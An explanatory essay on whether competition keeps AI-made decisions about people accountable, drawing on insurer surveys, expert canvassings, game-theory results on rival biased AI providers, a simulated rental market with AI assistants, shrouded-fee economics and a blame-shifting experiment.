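# Do market forces limit the delegation of decisions to AI?

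## The question and the terms it needs

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, such as which applicant gets an interview, what a driver pays for insurance, which posts someone sees first, and whether a family qualifies for a benefit. Each use raises the questions of how much say the people affected keep and who answers for mistakes. Writers disagree about what determines the answers. Some expect competition to be the main limit on delegation, since customers can refuse products that take control away from them. Others think that the firms and governments running the systems gain from automation nobody can question. Still others argue that competition itself pushes people out of decisions, because a firm that pays staff to check its software is at a disadvantage against a rival that does not.

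### Who is who when software refuses a claim

Suppose a health insurer buys software that checks each treatment request against the patient's records and insurance policy, and lets the software refuse requests that do not match them. The software refuses a scan that a patient's doctor ordered. The company that built the software is the *provider*. The insurer, which uses it to make decisions, is the *deployer*. In the United States, the patient's employer has often chosen the plan and pays much of its price, which makes the employer the insurer's *customer*. The patient is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. She did not choose the software and probably does not know it exists.

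The European Union's AI Act legally distinguishes the first two. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its authority. One company can be both, as when an insurer writes its own software. A person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is neither, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. That person is both customer and decision subject, so the chatbot company loses a user if the plan is bad. The patient with the letter has no such direct influence over the software company.

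*Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of US state insurance regulators, covers 93 health insurers whose answers were due in January 2025. Of these, 78 already used AI somewhere in the business. Only eight of the 78 had built their systems entirely in-house, and 65 relied on outside developers or components to some degree, so provider and deployer usually differ. Among the 76 insurers that sell cover to individuals, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve "prior authorizations", the permissions that a patient needs before treatment, and 29 had such a system in operation. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI to refuse them, and four had such a system in operation.

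Insurers' own accounts to their regulators therefore suggested that refusals by software alone were rare at that date. Several insurers wrote that a member of staff makes every final decision to refuse. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* reports that Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have now banned insurers from using AI as the sole decision-maker in such refusals. Market forces may therefore not fully explain why an insurer keeps a person in the process today.

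### Agency, delegation and the ways of answering for a decision

*Human agency* means a person's ability to understand, make, refuse or reverse the decisions that shape their life. The patient loses some agency if the letter gives no reason she can understand, and more if she has no way to get the refusal reversed. *Delegation* means letting an AI system make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person used to make. For example, if a doctor employed by the insurer signs several hundred recommendations in an afternoon without opening the files, the software has in practice settled those cases.

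Delegation need not reduce agency. A driver who follows a navigation app lets it choose the route, but she can ignore it at any junction and may reach places she could not have found alone. Delegation becomes a problem when people cannot take the decision back, or when somebody else has delegated a decision about them.

*Human review* requires a person who checks an AI decision and has the time and authority to change it. The doctor signing in bulk has the authority but not the time, so that arrangement does not count. *Accountability* is a wider term, which requires someone identifiable to explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong, and bear a loss for the error. Some of these conditions can be met without the others. For example, an insurer that gives way on appeal has corrected its refusal, but if it only pays for the scan it already owed, it has lost nothing by the error. *Opaque automation*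 means automated decisions whose grounds the people affected cannot see or contest.

*Exit* means leaving a product or supplier for another. It is the main way customers penalise a seller, and it needs no court or regulator. It works only if customers have an alternative worth moving to, have some idea that there is a reason to move, and matter to the seller's income. The patient could ask her employer to change insurers, or give up the employer's plan and buy her own, perhaps at a much higher price, but either would be harder than switching brands of an everyday product.

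Economists have two standard explanations of why exit can fail. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. When an insurer buys software, for example, the patient is not part of the deal but bears part of the cost of the software's mistakes. *Information asymmetry* means that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other cannot easily check. An employer comparing two health plans can see the premiums, but it cannot easily find out how often each insurer's software refuses treatment that the policy covers.

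### What experts expected in 2022 and 2026

Both the market answer and the powerful-interests answer appear in *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), which reports a canvassing of experts by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, and Elon University. The organisers emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, and 540 responded between 29 June and 8 August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They asked whether, by 2035, the design of AI systems would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of those who answered, 56% said it would not and 44% said it would.

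Respondents then explained their answers, and the explanations were grouped into themes. A leading theme on the pessimistic side was that "powerful interests have little incentive to honor human agency". On this view, capitalist and authoritarian elites run or influence the tools the public depends on, and gain little by giving individuals more control over them. The opposing theme on the optimistic side was that "businesses will protect human agency because the marketplace demands it". On this view, firms will build in human control to stay useful to customers, keep ahead of competitors and hold the public's trust.

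The totals don't measure support for these two propositions, because some respondents on each side gave other reasons. Some pessimists stressed that people like convenience and seldom use the controls they already have, or that the systems are too complex for users to steer. Neither argument assumes that anyone powerful wants opacity. Some optimists expected regulation, better design ethics and new social norms to solve the problem, a forecast that doesn't rely on customers. The list of themes doesn't include counts, so we can't tell from it how many of the 44% relied on the market.

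Two people with the same picture of 2035 could also answer the question differently because they read "easily" or "most" differently. The methods section describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that systems will allow control, so some of them may have been stating a hope rather than a forecast. The question also doesn't cover accountability, since a system might give its user excellent controls and the decision subject none.

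Respondents also opted in, and Anderson and Rainie state that the results do not generalize beyond the people who took part. Of the 342 who named their main area of interest, 37% were professors or teachers and 5% were entrepreneurs or business leaders, so the predictions came mostly from people who do not decide what firms build.

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports in full a further survey that the same two researchers ran for Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center. They invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 answered at least part of the survey between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, with roughly 330 to 360 answers to each question. The sample was again nonrandom. Some 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. When asked what share of people's activities and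 decisions AI would "influence, guide or control" by then, 19% chose nearly all, 37% most and 24% about half.

The first two of those shares also add up to 56%, but this is a coincidence. The researchers asked a different question, so the figure doesn't show whether opinion has changed since 2022. "Influence, guide or control" covers everything from a film recommendation to a refused mortgage, so a respondent could expect AI to influence most decisions and still expect people to make them. Respondents were divided over whether most people would welcome the change, with 31% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% the reverse, and 33% an even balance. Loss of agency was the greatest worry in their essays, and the remedies they called for were largely institutional, including independent audits and a legal right to contest automated decisions.

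Both surveys help identify which arguments informed people take seriously, but they are not evidence of outcomes. A majority of experts can be wrong about an industry, and these majorities come from people who chose to reply. Testing the arguments requires looking at what firms, customers and governments do, which is easier once we state what would make a firm keep a person in the process.

### A simple model of when review pays

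The model below is this text's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm uses AI to make a large number of similar decisions and considers paying a person to review each one. Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the share of decisions in which review corrects an error;
- *d*, the share of uncorrected errors for which the firm ends up paying;
- *L*, the firm's loss when it does pay, including fines, damages and lost business;
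- *g*, the firm's gain from an uncorrected error, such as money kept on a claim it should have met;
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one decision.

Without review, a share *p* of decisions go out wrong when a reviewer would have put them right. On each of these the firm gains *g* and, with probability *d*, loses *L*, so that its expected loss is *dL* − *g*. Review removes that loss but costs *c* every time, whether or not there was an error to find. The value of review to the firm, per decision, is therefore

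*p*(*dL* − *g*) − *c*.

Take a review cost of $5, errors that review would correct in 3% of decisions, and a loss of $1,000 when the firm pays.

| Share of errors the firm pays for (*d*) | Gain per uncorrected error (*g*) | Value of review at $5 | Value if review were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | −$2 | +$3 |
| 0.3 | $0 | +$4 | +$9 |
| 0.3 | $400 | −$8 | −$3 |

In the first row, the firm drops review because it pays for too few of its errors to justify the expense. If it had to pay for three errors in ten instead of one, it would keep its reviewers. For a firm that gains nothing from errors, review becomes worthwhile at *d* = 5 ÷ (0.03 × 1,000), or one error in six. The firm in the last row gains $400 from each uncorrected error against an expected penalty of $300, so it would turn down review even if it were free, and faster reviewers would not change its decision. It would have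 to pay for about 57% of its errors before review at $5 became worthwhile.

Review is profitable only if an exposed error costs the firm more than the money it withheld. If the worst an insurer faces after wrongly refusing a claim is an order to pay it, then *L* equals *g*, and *dL* − *g* cannot rise above zero even if every error is discovered.

American insurance gives some indication of *d*, though the evidence does not concern AI specifically. Carroll (2025), citing the health-policy organisation KFF, reports that 11.7% of prior-authorization refusals were appealed in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Of those appeals, 81.7% overturned the refusal, so just under one refusal in ten was reversed. That share is only a rough guide to *d*, because people presumably appeal the cases they expect to win and many of the other refusals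 may have been correct. But most refusals went unchallenged, and an unchallenged error is unlikely to cost the insurer anything.

By contrast, when software wrongly approves a claim, the insurer pays money it did not owe and bears that loss even if nobody complains. In the model, *g* is then negative. Although this gives insurers a reason to guard approvals most closely, in the NAIC survey they reported far more interest in automating approvals than refusals. This is weak evidence against the view that insurers profit from wrongful refusals and fear no consequences, because the companies were describing themselves to their regulators, and fear of the law could produce the same pattern as fear of losing customers.

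The formula leaves out the harm to the patient. Let *H* be the harm from an uncorrected error, net of anything the firm gains by it. Review is worth having for society as a whole when *pH* exceeds *c*. If *H* is $1,000, review in the example yields a net benefit of $25 per decision, but the firm in the first row still drops it. More exactly, then, the claim that market forces limit delegation is that exit, reputation and rivalry keep *dL* − *g* close enough to *H* for firms to retain the review that people would want. This version still omits the value a person may place on being able to question a decision that turns out to be right.

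The positions differ on how large the terms in the formula are. Those who trust markets think that *d* and *L* are large, because people who suffer from errors find out, complain and leave. They also think that *g* is small or short-lived, because a firm that profits from mistreating customers gives competitors a chance to take them. Those who stress powerful interests think that *g* is often large and that a firm can lower *d* by hiding the reasons for its decisions. They add that *L* is small for a government agency unless courts or voters raise it, because the people affected by the agency's decisions usually cannot go elsewhere.

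The argument that competition itself removes people from decisions depends on *c* and *p*. Review takes time as well as money, so if rivals answer in seconds, *c* includes the loss of customers who won't wait. Better software also lowers *p*. If the share of errors that review would correct falls from 3% to 1% and the rest of the table's second row stays the same, the value of review to the firm drops from +$4 to −$2. The firm then dismisses its reviewers, even though it is as answerable for each mistake as before. With *H* at $1,000, everyone together would still have gained $5 per decision by keeping them.

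## The case that markets keep AI decisions accountable

Proponents of the market view argue that a firm loses customers if it lets software make bad decisions. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, took this position in the 2022 canvassing by Anderson and Rainie. He expected automated decisions to be more accurate and timely than human ones on average, since otherwise nobody would use them, and he expected people to be able to override most of them. He argued that companies would find no buyers for systems that do not improve people's lives.

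Geoff Livingston, a marketing executive at the analytics company Evalueserve, told Anderson and Rainie that customers will leave when an automated system disappoints them, and that competitors with a more user-friendly product will welcome them. He thought firms would succeed by letting customers opt in and later opt out, and might even earn more by offering more manual control. Another respondent, Fred Baker, a longtime leader of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, expected people to make their opinions known, "if only in arrears", and to replace or ignore a service that makes errors.

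An anonymous telecommunications policy expert argued that people want the option of being in control, so products that offer it will dominate the market. The expert cited cars as evidence. Most American cars change gear automatically, but many let the driver take over. Drivers can often switch off stability control, though usually not anti-lock brakes. The expert still expected full automation of tasks that need rapid action, or that people find boring or hard to do well.

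### From a bad decision to a lost customer

According to this argument, customers notice when a system decides badly and can switch suppliers. Rivals gain by offering them better decisions or more control. The firm foresees this, so it keeps control and review in its product before it loses any customers.

Competition can protect all customers even when only some of them compare alternatives. If a tenth of an app's users do so and the company cannot tell which tenth, it has to treat everyone well to keep that tenth. This protection weakens if the software can identify those users and treat only them better. Customers also don't need to understand a system to put pressure on the company using it. Someone whose bank keeps blocking her card can change banks without learning how the fraud filter works.

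Markets can also separate the control people want from the control they don't. A law requiring a manual override for every automatic function would have given drivers a switch for their anti-lock brakes, which presumably few of them want. But the car example can't test this claim without separate evidence of what drivers want, because the presence of an override can always be explained by saying that drivers valued it, and its absence by saying that they didn't care. Car makers must also satisfy safety regulators, so buyers alone did not determine which functions have overrides.

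Two respondents whom Anderson and Rainie grouped under the same theme had doubts about it. Peter Rothman, a lecturer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, cited evidence that satellite navigation impairs people's own ability to find their way. He thought a better design might avoid this, but nobody sells one because users are satisfied with what they have. Competitors gain nothing by preventing a loss that users don't notice. Peter Suber, who directs Harvard's Open Access Project, agreed that there will be big money in tools that help people decide, but added that some developers will build them to steer people towards the developers' own political or economic interests.

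### Rival providers with different biases

The strongest formal version of the market argument is in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). They prove that competition can protect a user even if every provider wants to steer her, as long as the providers' biases differ in the right way. Their example is a doctor who consults several AI systems about treatment. Each system favours better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours the drugs of the company that built or sponsored it.

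The game runs as follows.

1. Each provider commits to a rule for how its system will converse, as a company does when it trains and releases a model.
2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the systems.
3. A case comes up. The user sees some of the facts and the systems see others.
4. They converse, and the user chooses an action.
5. The user and every provider receive a payoff that depends on her action and on the true state of the case.

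Providers in this game care about what the user does, even when she relies on another provider's system. The proofs concern *Nash equilibria*, sets of rules where no provider can gain by changing only its own rule. The benchmark is what the user would get from a perfectly aligned provider, one with exactly her goals.

Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for the payoff of provider *i*. The condition is that there are non-negative weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *k* such that, for every action and state,

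|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *k* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted mixture of the providers' goals, shifted up or down by a fixed amount, comes within ε of the user's goals, though no single provider needs to have goals close to hers.

In an invented example, a doctor values drug A at 0.5 and drug B at 0.3 for a certain patient. Provider 1 adds 0.4 to A's value because A's maker sponsors the provider, and provider 2 adds 0.4 to B's value because B's maker sponsors that provider.

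| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Provider 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Provider 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two providers | 0.7 | 0.5 |

For each drug, the average is the doctor's valuation plus 0.2. So the condition holds exactly with equal weights, even though provider 2 ranks the drugs in the wrong order.

Rivalry between the providers then helps her. Suppose half her patients are like this one and the other half do better on drug B, at 0.5 against 0.3 on drug A. The doctor cannot tell the two groups apart, but both systems can. She averages 0.4 by guessing and would average 0.5 if she knew which drug was better for each patient. Provider 1 would like her to prescribe A to everyone, because it would then average 0.8, compared with 0.7 if she knew. Provider 2 would average only 0.4 if everyone got A, but 0.7 if she knew, so it tells her.

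The general proof uses the same logic. A weighted mixture of the providers' goals approximates the user's goals, so if better information helps her, at least one provider must also gain by informing her. An outcome that leaves her much worse off therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues derive three guarantees. One is that if a perfectly aligned provider could teach the user which action is best, she gets within 2ε of that provider's benchmark in every equilibrium. Another gives the same bound if she evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one, as an employer might sign with one supplier after a trial. This guarantee needs no assumption about how much an aligned provider could teach her, and it is the closest to the exit argument because customers usually choose one supplier.

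The other guarantee covers a user who reasons imperfectly but reports her beliefs honestly and tends to choose better options, though not always the best. The proof also assumes that her information and the systems' information overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. Its error terms shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions and a 10% allowance for failure, it takes about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee that she misjudges an action's value by at most 0.1. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show this.

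Having several biased providers is not enough, because they must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to win as many acquittals as possible. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer, instead of the 2 she would get if every verdict were correct.

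### Biases that competition does not cancel

Now suppose there are no drug sponsors and both providers make money from use. The doctor has a third option, to put off prescribing and keep using the app, which is worth 0.45 to her for either type of patient. Both providers value that option 0.4 more than she does and otherwise share her values, so each values the right drug at 0.5, the wrong drug at 0.3 and delay at 0.85. Any weighted average of two identical sets of values is that same set, so no weighting removes the providers' shared bias toward delay.

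If both systems withhold information, the doctor can get 0.4 by guessing or 0.45 by waiting, so she waits. Each provider then gets 0.85, the most it can, so neither has a reason to inform her. She could switch at any time, but the other system is no better. The problem eases if each provider gains only from use of its own app. The provider she is not using then values her delay at 0.45 and a correct prescription at 0.5, which gives it a reason to inform her.

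How often real markets meet the condition depends on where the biases come from. Sponsorship by competing drug makers fits it well. Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all try to match the user's goals but have random biases. If those biases are independent, the average across a large enough group of providers will be close to her goals. With two actions, two states and equal weights, their formula shows that 254 providers are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Better-chosen weights might require far fewer. But firms with the same business model are unlikely to have independent biases, and adding more of them would not help.

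The experiments give the condition some support. In one, a language model with a fixed prompt stood in for the user and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, while 100 rewordings of the prompt stood in for providers. The best weighted mixture of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single rewording. In a similar test against average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%. Mixtures of up to nine language models also matched the survey answers of individual Americans better than the best single model did. A plain average did worse than the best single system on films, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, even if no one has found them.

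But these tests measured average error, whereas the theorem limits the largest error for any action in any state. Rewording a prompt also produces scattered errors, the kind that mixing removes. Collina and colleagues got similar results with more varied prompts, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, though none of these had a commercial motive. They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the bound predicts, and in most cases she gained significantly from a second provider. This is encouraging for markets with few competitors, but the results were calculated from small payoff tables, not observed in competition between firms.

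The theorems also assume a very capable user. Except in the version with imperfect reasoning, she knows how each system behaves, questions it in the best possible way and draws the correct conclusions from its answers. She can switch systems without spending money, time or effort. The theorems also require the providers to reach an equilibrium, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is hard to compute even in simpler settings.

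The result is limited as evidence about delegation for two further reasons. First, the model assumes that the user always makes the final decision herself, which is the control that the market is supposed to preserve. Second, competition protects whoever chooses the system. When an insurer buys software to assess claims, the insurer is the user, and if it gains from wrongful refusals, competition among software companies would give it systems that are better at serving that goal. Patients would benefit only if they or their employers could punish the insurer.

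### Many users with different needs

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the analysis to markets with many users who want different things. They find that the outcome depends heavily on whether providers can treat users differently. In the *personalised* game, a provider can commit to a separate conversation rule for each user, as the provider of a chatbot with accounts and memory might. In the *anonymous* game, it offers everyone the same rule, as a company does when it releases a model that anyone can download.

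The condition for the personalised game is *Weak Market Alignment*. Each provider's payoff must split into separate parts, one for each user's action, and for each user, some non-negative mixture of the providers' parts for her action must approximate her goals. If this holds, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the providers share.

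The same condition does not protect users in the anonymous game, where each provider has to offer everyone the same system. Suppose two users need the same piece of information. Provider 1 gains 0.25 if user 1 acts on it correctly, and 0.75 if user 2 settles for a safe default. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. With personalised systems, provider 1 informs user 1, provider 2 informs user 2, and both users do well. In the anonymous game, informing one user informs both. A provider that shares the information would gain 0.25 but lose 0.75, so both providers stay silent and both users do poorly.

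A stronger condition can restore the protection, namely that each provider's goals are a non-negative mixture of the users' own goals, so that the provider benefits when its users do. One new user with unusual preferences can still destroy the guarantee for everyone else in the anonymous game, but existing users keep it in the personalised game.

This complicates the market argument, because markets favour the products that know most about their users. That knowledge lets several suitably different providers compete for each person separately, but a single provider could use it to decide what to hide from each user.

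To test the conditions, Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups in survey data as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of models came closer to the groups' views as the number of models grew, but not equally for all groups. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. However the researchers divided the population, the hardest groups to match had errors 5% to 20% above average. The models were not competing for users, so the test concerns only the spread of their opinions. But it suggests that a market could serve most people well and still leave some groups with no provider close to their views.

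### Assistants that act for the customer

Few customers have the skill or patience that these theorems assume, but an AI assistant might supply both. It could read every contract, compare sellers, cancel unwanted extras and move its owner's business elsewhere. Sam Lehman-Wilzig, a professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, told Anderson and Rainie that AI "brands" would compete for users by letting them enter their own values and goals, so that the recommendations would largely match them. He limited this prediction to personal life, and expected AI systems to make public policy decisions without people in control.

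Sellers would adapt, however. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, studied their response in a simulated car-rental market, where language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six sellers. Sellers charged about $70 a day for a rental that cost them $80, and made up the difference through two fees deep in the contract. One was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter could avoid, by filling the tank. The other was a preselected optional bundle of up to $12, which an assistant could cancel online.

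Each market ran without assistants for eight periods, then split into parallel versions for another 24. In some versions half the renters received an assistant, and in others nobody did. One in ten renters never had an assistant, which let the researchers see whether sellers recovered their losses from renters without one. Some assistants could only advise and send reminders, while others could also cancel the bundle once the renter had approved the plan. Sellers kept their terms fixed in some versions. In the rest, they could change prices and fees, move a fee to a less visible part of the contract, or obstruct cancellation, for example by accepting it only by phone.

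In separate tests, the simulated renters without an assistant read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the bundle in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel for them raised this to 97%, and advice alone raised it to 93%, so most of the gain on this task did not require giving the software power to act. Unassisted renters also ended about one day in six with no car booked and had to pay for taxis, which never happened with either kind of assistant.

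Across 30 markets, assistants that could cancel saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers kept their terms fixed. When sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70, of which $5.00 came from cheaper bills and $3.70 from securing a car. Sellers raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and recovered roughly half of the fee revenue they had lost, though the estimate is imprecise. They also cut their fees, and about one seller in five charged none in a given period.

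Economic theory suggests that people without assistants might pay for these savings, because sellers may raise the main price for everyone when some customers avoid a fee. A simpler version of the market, in which sellers followed fixed rules, predicted that renters who never had an assistant would pay an extra $3.60 a day. The observed increase was $0.38, with a margin of error of $0.94, so Huang and Xiao found no detectable burden. The reduced fees helped these renters too. However, the result depends on how sellers set their fees, and in other versions of the market the effect on unassisted renters ranged from an extra cost to a saving.

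The simulation gives the market argument limited support, since sellers took back some but not all of the gain from better-equipped customers. However, the simulated renters read contracts hundreds of times more often than real people do, judging by field data Huang and Xiao cite, in which only 0.1% to 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. Prices were also still moving when the simulation ended, so the lasting division of the gains could differ.

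Obstruction by sellers could also matter more in practice than in the simulation. When simulated sellers accepted cancellations only by phone, renters with assistants cancelled in time on 13% of rentals. Few sellers obstructed cancellation, because most chose to qualify for a transparency badge instead. But real companies have sued the makers of buying agents and put up barriers against bots. The simulated assistants also had no commercial interests, whereas a real assistant's provider may favour certain sellers or gain from keeping customers dependent on it.

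Even a loyal assistant can compare only what it can observe. It can find a fee in a rental contract and work out the total price, but it would struggle as much as an employer to find out which insurer's software wrongly refuses the most claims.

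## The case that firms and governments gain from opaque automation

Insurers have little reason to tell customers how often their software wrongly refuses claims. Christopher Savage, a Washington-based expert on legal and regulatory issues, raised a broader concern with Anderson and Rainie. He suspected that most of the AI systems available to most people would come from organisations with an interest in steering their decisions, though he accepted that a well-deployed system could in theory help people decide rationally in their own interest.

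Alejandro Pisanty, an internet researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, named enterprise and government as the two obstacles to human agency. He expected them to both cooperate and struggle over the technology, leaving citizens very little chance to influence the outcome. Greg Sherwin, who works on digital experimentation at Singularity University, predicted that the people who own and control the algorithms would use them to exploit workers, markets and everyone else. He also expected them to presume people guilty and treat the lack of an algorithmic flag as "a kind of machine-generated alibi". If software froze a customer's bank account, she would then have to clear herself without knowing what counted against her.

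Collina and colleagues showed that competition can protect users even when every provider wants to steer them, so Savage's point does not by itself defeat the market argument. His worry applies most clearly where providers share a bias or where users cannot find out what a system does. Pisanty's two obstacles could also restrain each other, since governments sue firms and firms sometimes resist governments. His pessimism is justified only if citizens gain little from these conflicts.

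Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed to allow* (2023) reports that the powerful-interests argument was the most common one among participants in the same canvassing. Aram Sinnreich, who chairs communication studies at American University, saw no political or financial incentive for powerful organisations to let people intervene in automated decisions. He suggested that institutions use AI partly to "avoid accountability for the consequences of their decisions". Rich Miller, chief executive of the company Telematica, expected users to get only an illusion of supervising the AI, because the illusion helps adoption. If he is right, customers who demand control may still not get it.

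Thomas Levenson, who teaches science writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave more ordinary motives. An automated system often costs less per decision than staff do, and the technology hides the system's built-in assumptions, which tend to favour whoever is already successful. On this account, a firm can automate to save money, without intending to hide anything, and then find that fewer people question the results. In a competitive market, though, this can last only if something stops a more open rival from taking the firm's customers.

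### Why an honest rival may not win the customers

Gabaix and Laibson identified one such obstacle in their 2006 paper, *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. *Shrouding* is their word for hiding a product feature, such as an extra charge, that the seller could reveal at almost no cost. If every buyer reasoned carefully, shrouding would backfire, because buyers would assume that a hidden charge is large. The model therefore includes some buyers who do not think about the charge unless somebody shows it to them.

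In a simple example, a product costs $100 to supply, and an honest firm charges $100 for it. A rival advertises a price of $70 and collects another $30 through a hidden charge, which an informed buyer can avoid with $10 worth of effort. The rival breaks even if all its customers pay the charge. If the honest firm warns buyers about the charge, those who hear the warning stay with the rival, because they can now avoid the charge and get the product for $80, counting their effort. The rival loses money on them, but the honest firm gains nothing from its campaign.

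Gabaix and Laibson describe a hotel that sells a $100 room for $80 and makes up the difference on parking, telephone calls and room service. Neither the hotel nor an honest competitor gains by educating the guests, even if advertising is free and the market has many sellers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

The rival cannot keep its price at $70 if many customers learn to avoid the charge. If a share α of them remain unaware, it breaks even at a price of 100 − 30α dollars.

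| Share of customers unaware | Rival's advertised price | Total cost to an informed buyer | Total cost to an unaware buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 | $80 | $100 |
| 50% | $85 | $95 | $115 |
| 20% | $94 | $104 | $124 |

An informed buyer prefers the rival as long as her total is below $100, which requires more than a third of customers to be unaware. In general, shrouding can persist when

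α > *e* / *p̄*,

where *e* is the cost of avoiding the charge and *p̄* is the largest hidden charge a firm can impose. In the last row of the table, informed buyers would do better at the honest firm. Firms in the model then disclose the charge, cut it to $10 and advertise a price of $90, so that everybody pays $100.

The same arithmetic applies to automated refusals that customers can appeal. Suppose a travel insurer needs $100 per policy to pay every valid claim. A rival uses software that wrongly refuses valid claims worth an average of $30 per policy, but it pays anyone who appeals. If nobody appeals, the rival can sell its policy for $70. A customer who knows about the refusals can buy that policy and appeal any wrongful refusal, at an average cost of $10 in time and effort, which leaves her $20 better off than with the honest insurer. Even if only half of her appeals succeed, her average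 total is $95, including the claims that go unpaid. An appeal procedure that works for well-informed people can therefore help the practice survive, because the customers best able to expose it have a reason to stay.

Informed customers have no reason to stay with the rival if they cannot avoid the charge. If the rival rejects every appeal, an informed customer expects to pay $70 and lose $30 in claims, the same $100 that she would pay the honest insurer. An insurer that could pay every valid claim for $99 would win her by telling her the facts. However, Gabaix and Laibson note that firms in the model still hide an unavoidable charge if some buyers are unaware of it.

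An AI assistant that makes appeals easier can help shrouding survive or end it, depending on how many customers use it. If the assistant cuts the effort of appealing from $10 to $3, a policy from an insurer that relies on refusals becomes a better deal for customers who have the assistant. Shrouding could then survive with just over a tenth of customers unaware, instead of a third. It ends only if enough customers use an assistant to bring the unaware share below that level. Until then, the insurer raises its advertised price as more customers appeal, much as the sellers in Huang and Xiao's simulated rental market raised their daily rates when assistants avoided their fees.

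In the model, firms earn the same average profit per customer whether or not they hide charges, because competition turns the hidden revenue into lower advertised prices. Unaware customers pay for the discount that informed customers enjoy. An individual firm still hides the charge because it would otherwise have to advertise a higher price than its rivals and would lose the unaware buyers. Firms can therefore hide charges without a monopoly or a powerful elite, and adding competitors does not stop them.

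The evidence that Gabaix and Laibson cite for unaware buyers is old and concerns fees. In one survey, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In a British survey reported in 2000, about half of respondents had no idea what their bank charged for common services. A bank knows its fees and could publish them, but an insurer that automates decisions may not know how often its software is wrong, and finding out would require the reviewers it hoped to do without.

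Reputation can limit hidden charges as customers learn to avoid them, but new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new charges. Gabaix and Laibson include this learning in one extension of their model, where unaware customers pay the hidden charge a few times and then know to avoid it. With the numbers above, if one bad experience is enough and each customer faces the charge twice, the unaware share that guarantees a shrouded market rises from one third to two thirds. With three or more occasions, no share is high enough to guarantee one. Gabaix and Laibson also cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer such fees the longer they have held an account.

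Reputation should therefore work better for decisions that people encounter often, such as pricing in a delivery app, than for those they encounter rarely, such as the ruling on a large insurance claim. It also depends on a figure that buyers can compare. Printer buyers can compare ink cost per page, but Gabaix and Laibson point out that no single number sums up the fees on a bank account. Refusal rates would not be a reliable way to compare insurers either, since a high rate could mean bad software or many invalid claims.

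### Moving the blame along with the decision

Shrouding depends on people not knowing about a cost. Even when people know that a decision has harmed them, the firm or agency can escape the consequences if those people blame somebody else. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured how well this works in groups of four students in Zurich.

The first player in each group chose how to divide 20 points. A fair split gave everyone 5, while an unfair split gave the first and second players 9 each and the two others, the receivers, 1 each. The first player could also hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players, in any combination. Bartling and Fischbacher used these penalties to measure blame.

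First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have anticipated this, since 17% delegated when receivers could not punish anyone and 56% did when receivers could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, worth 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a ten-round version, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not start to blame first players who delegated more heavily.

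When punishment was possible, the unfair split occurred in 39% of groups where first players could delegate and 38% of groups where they could not. The samples are small, at 36 and 32 groups, but they suggest that the option to delegate mainly changed who was punished for the unfair split rather than how often it occurred.

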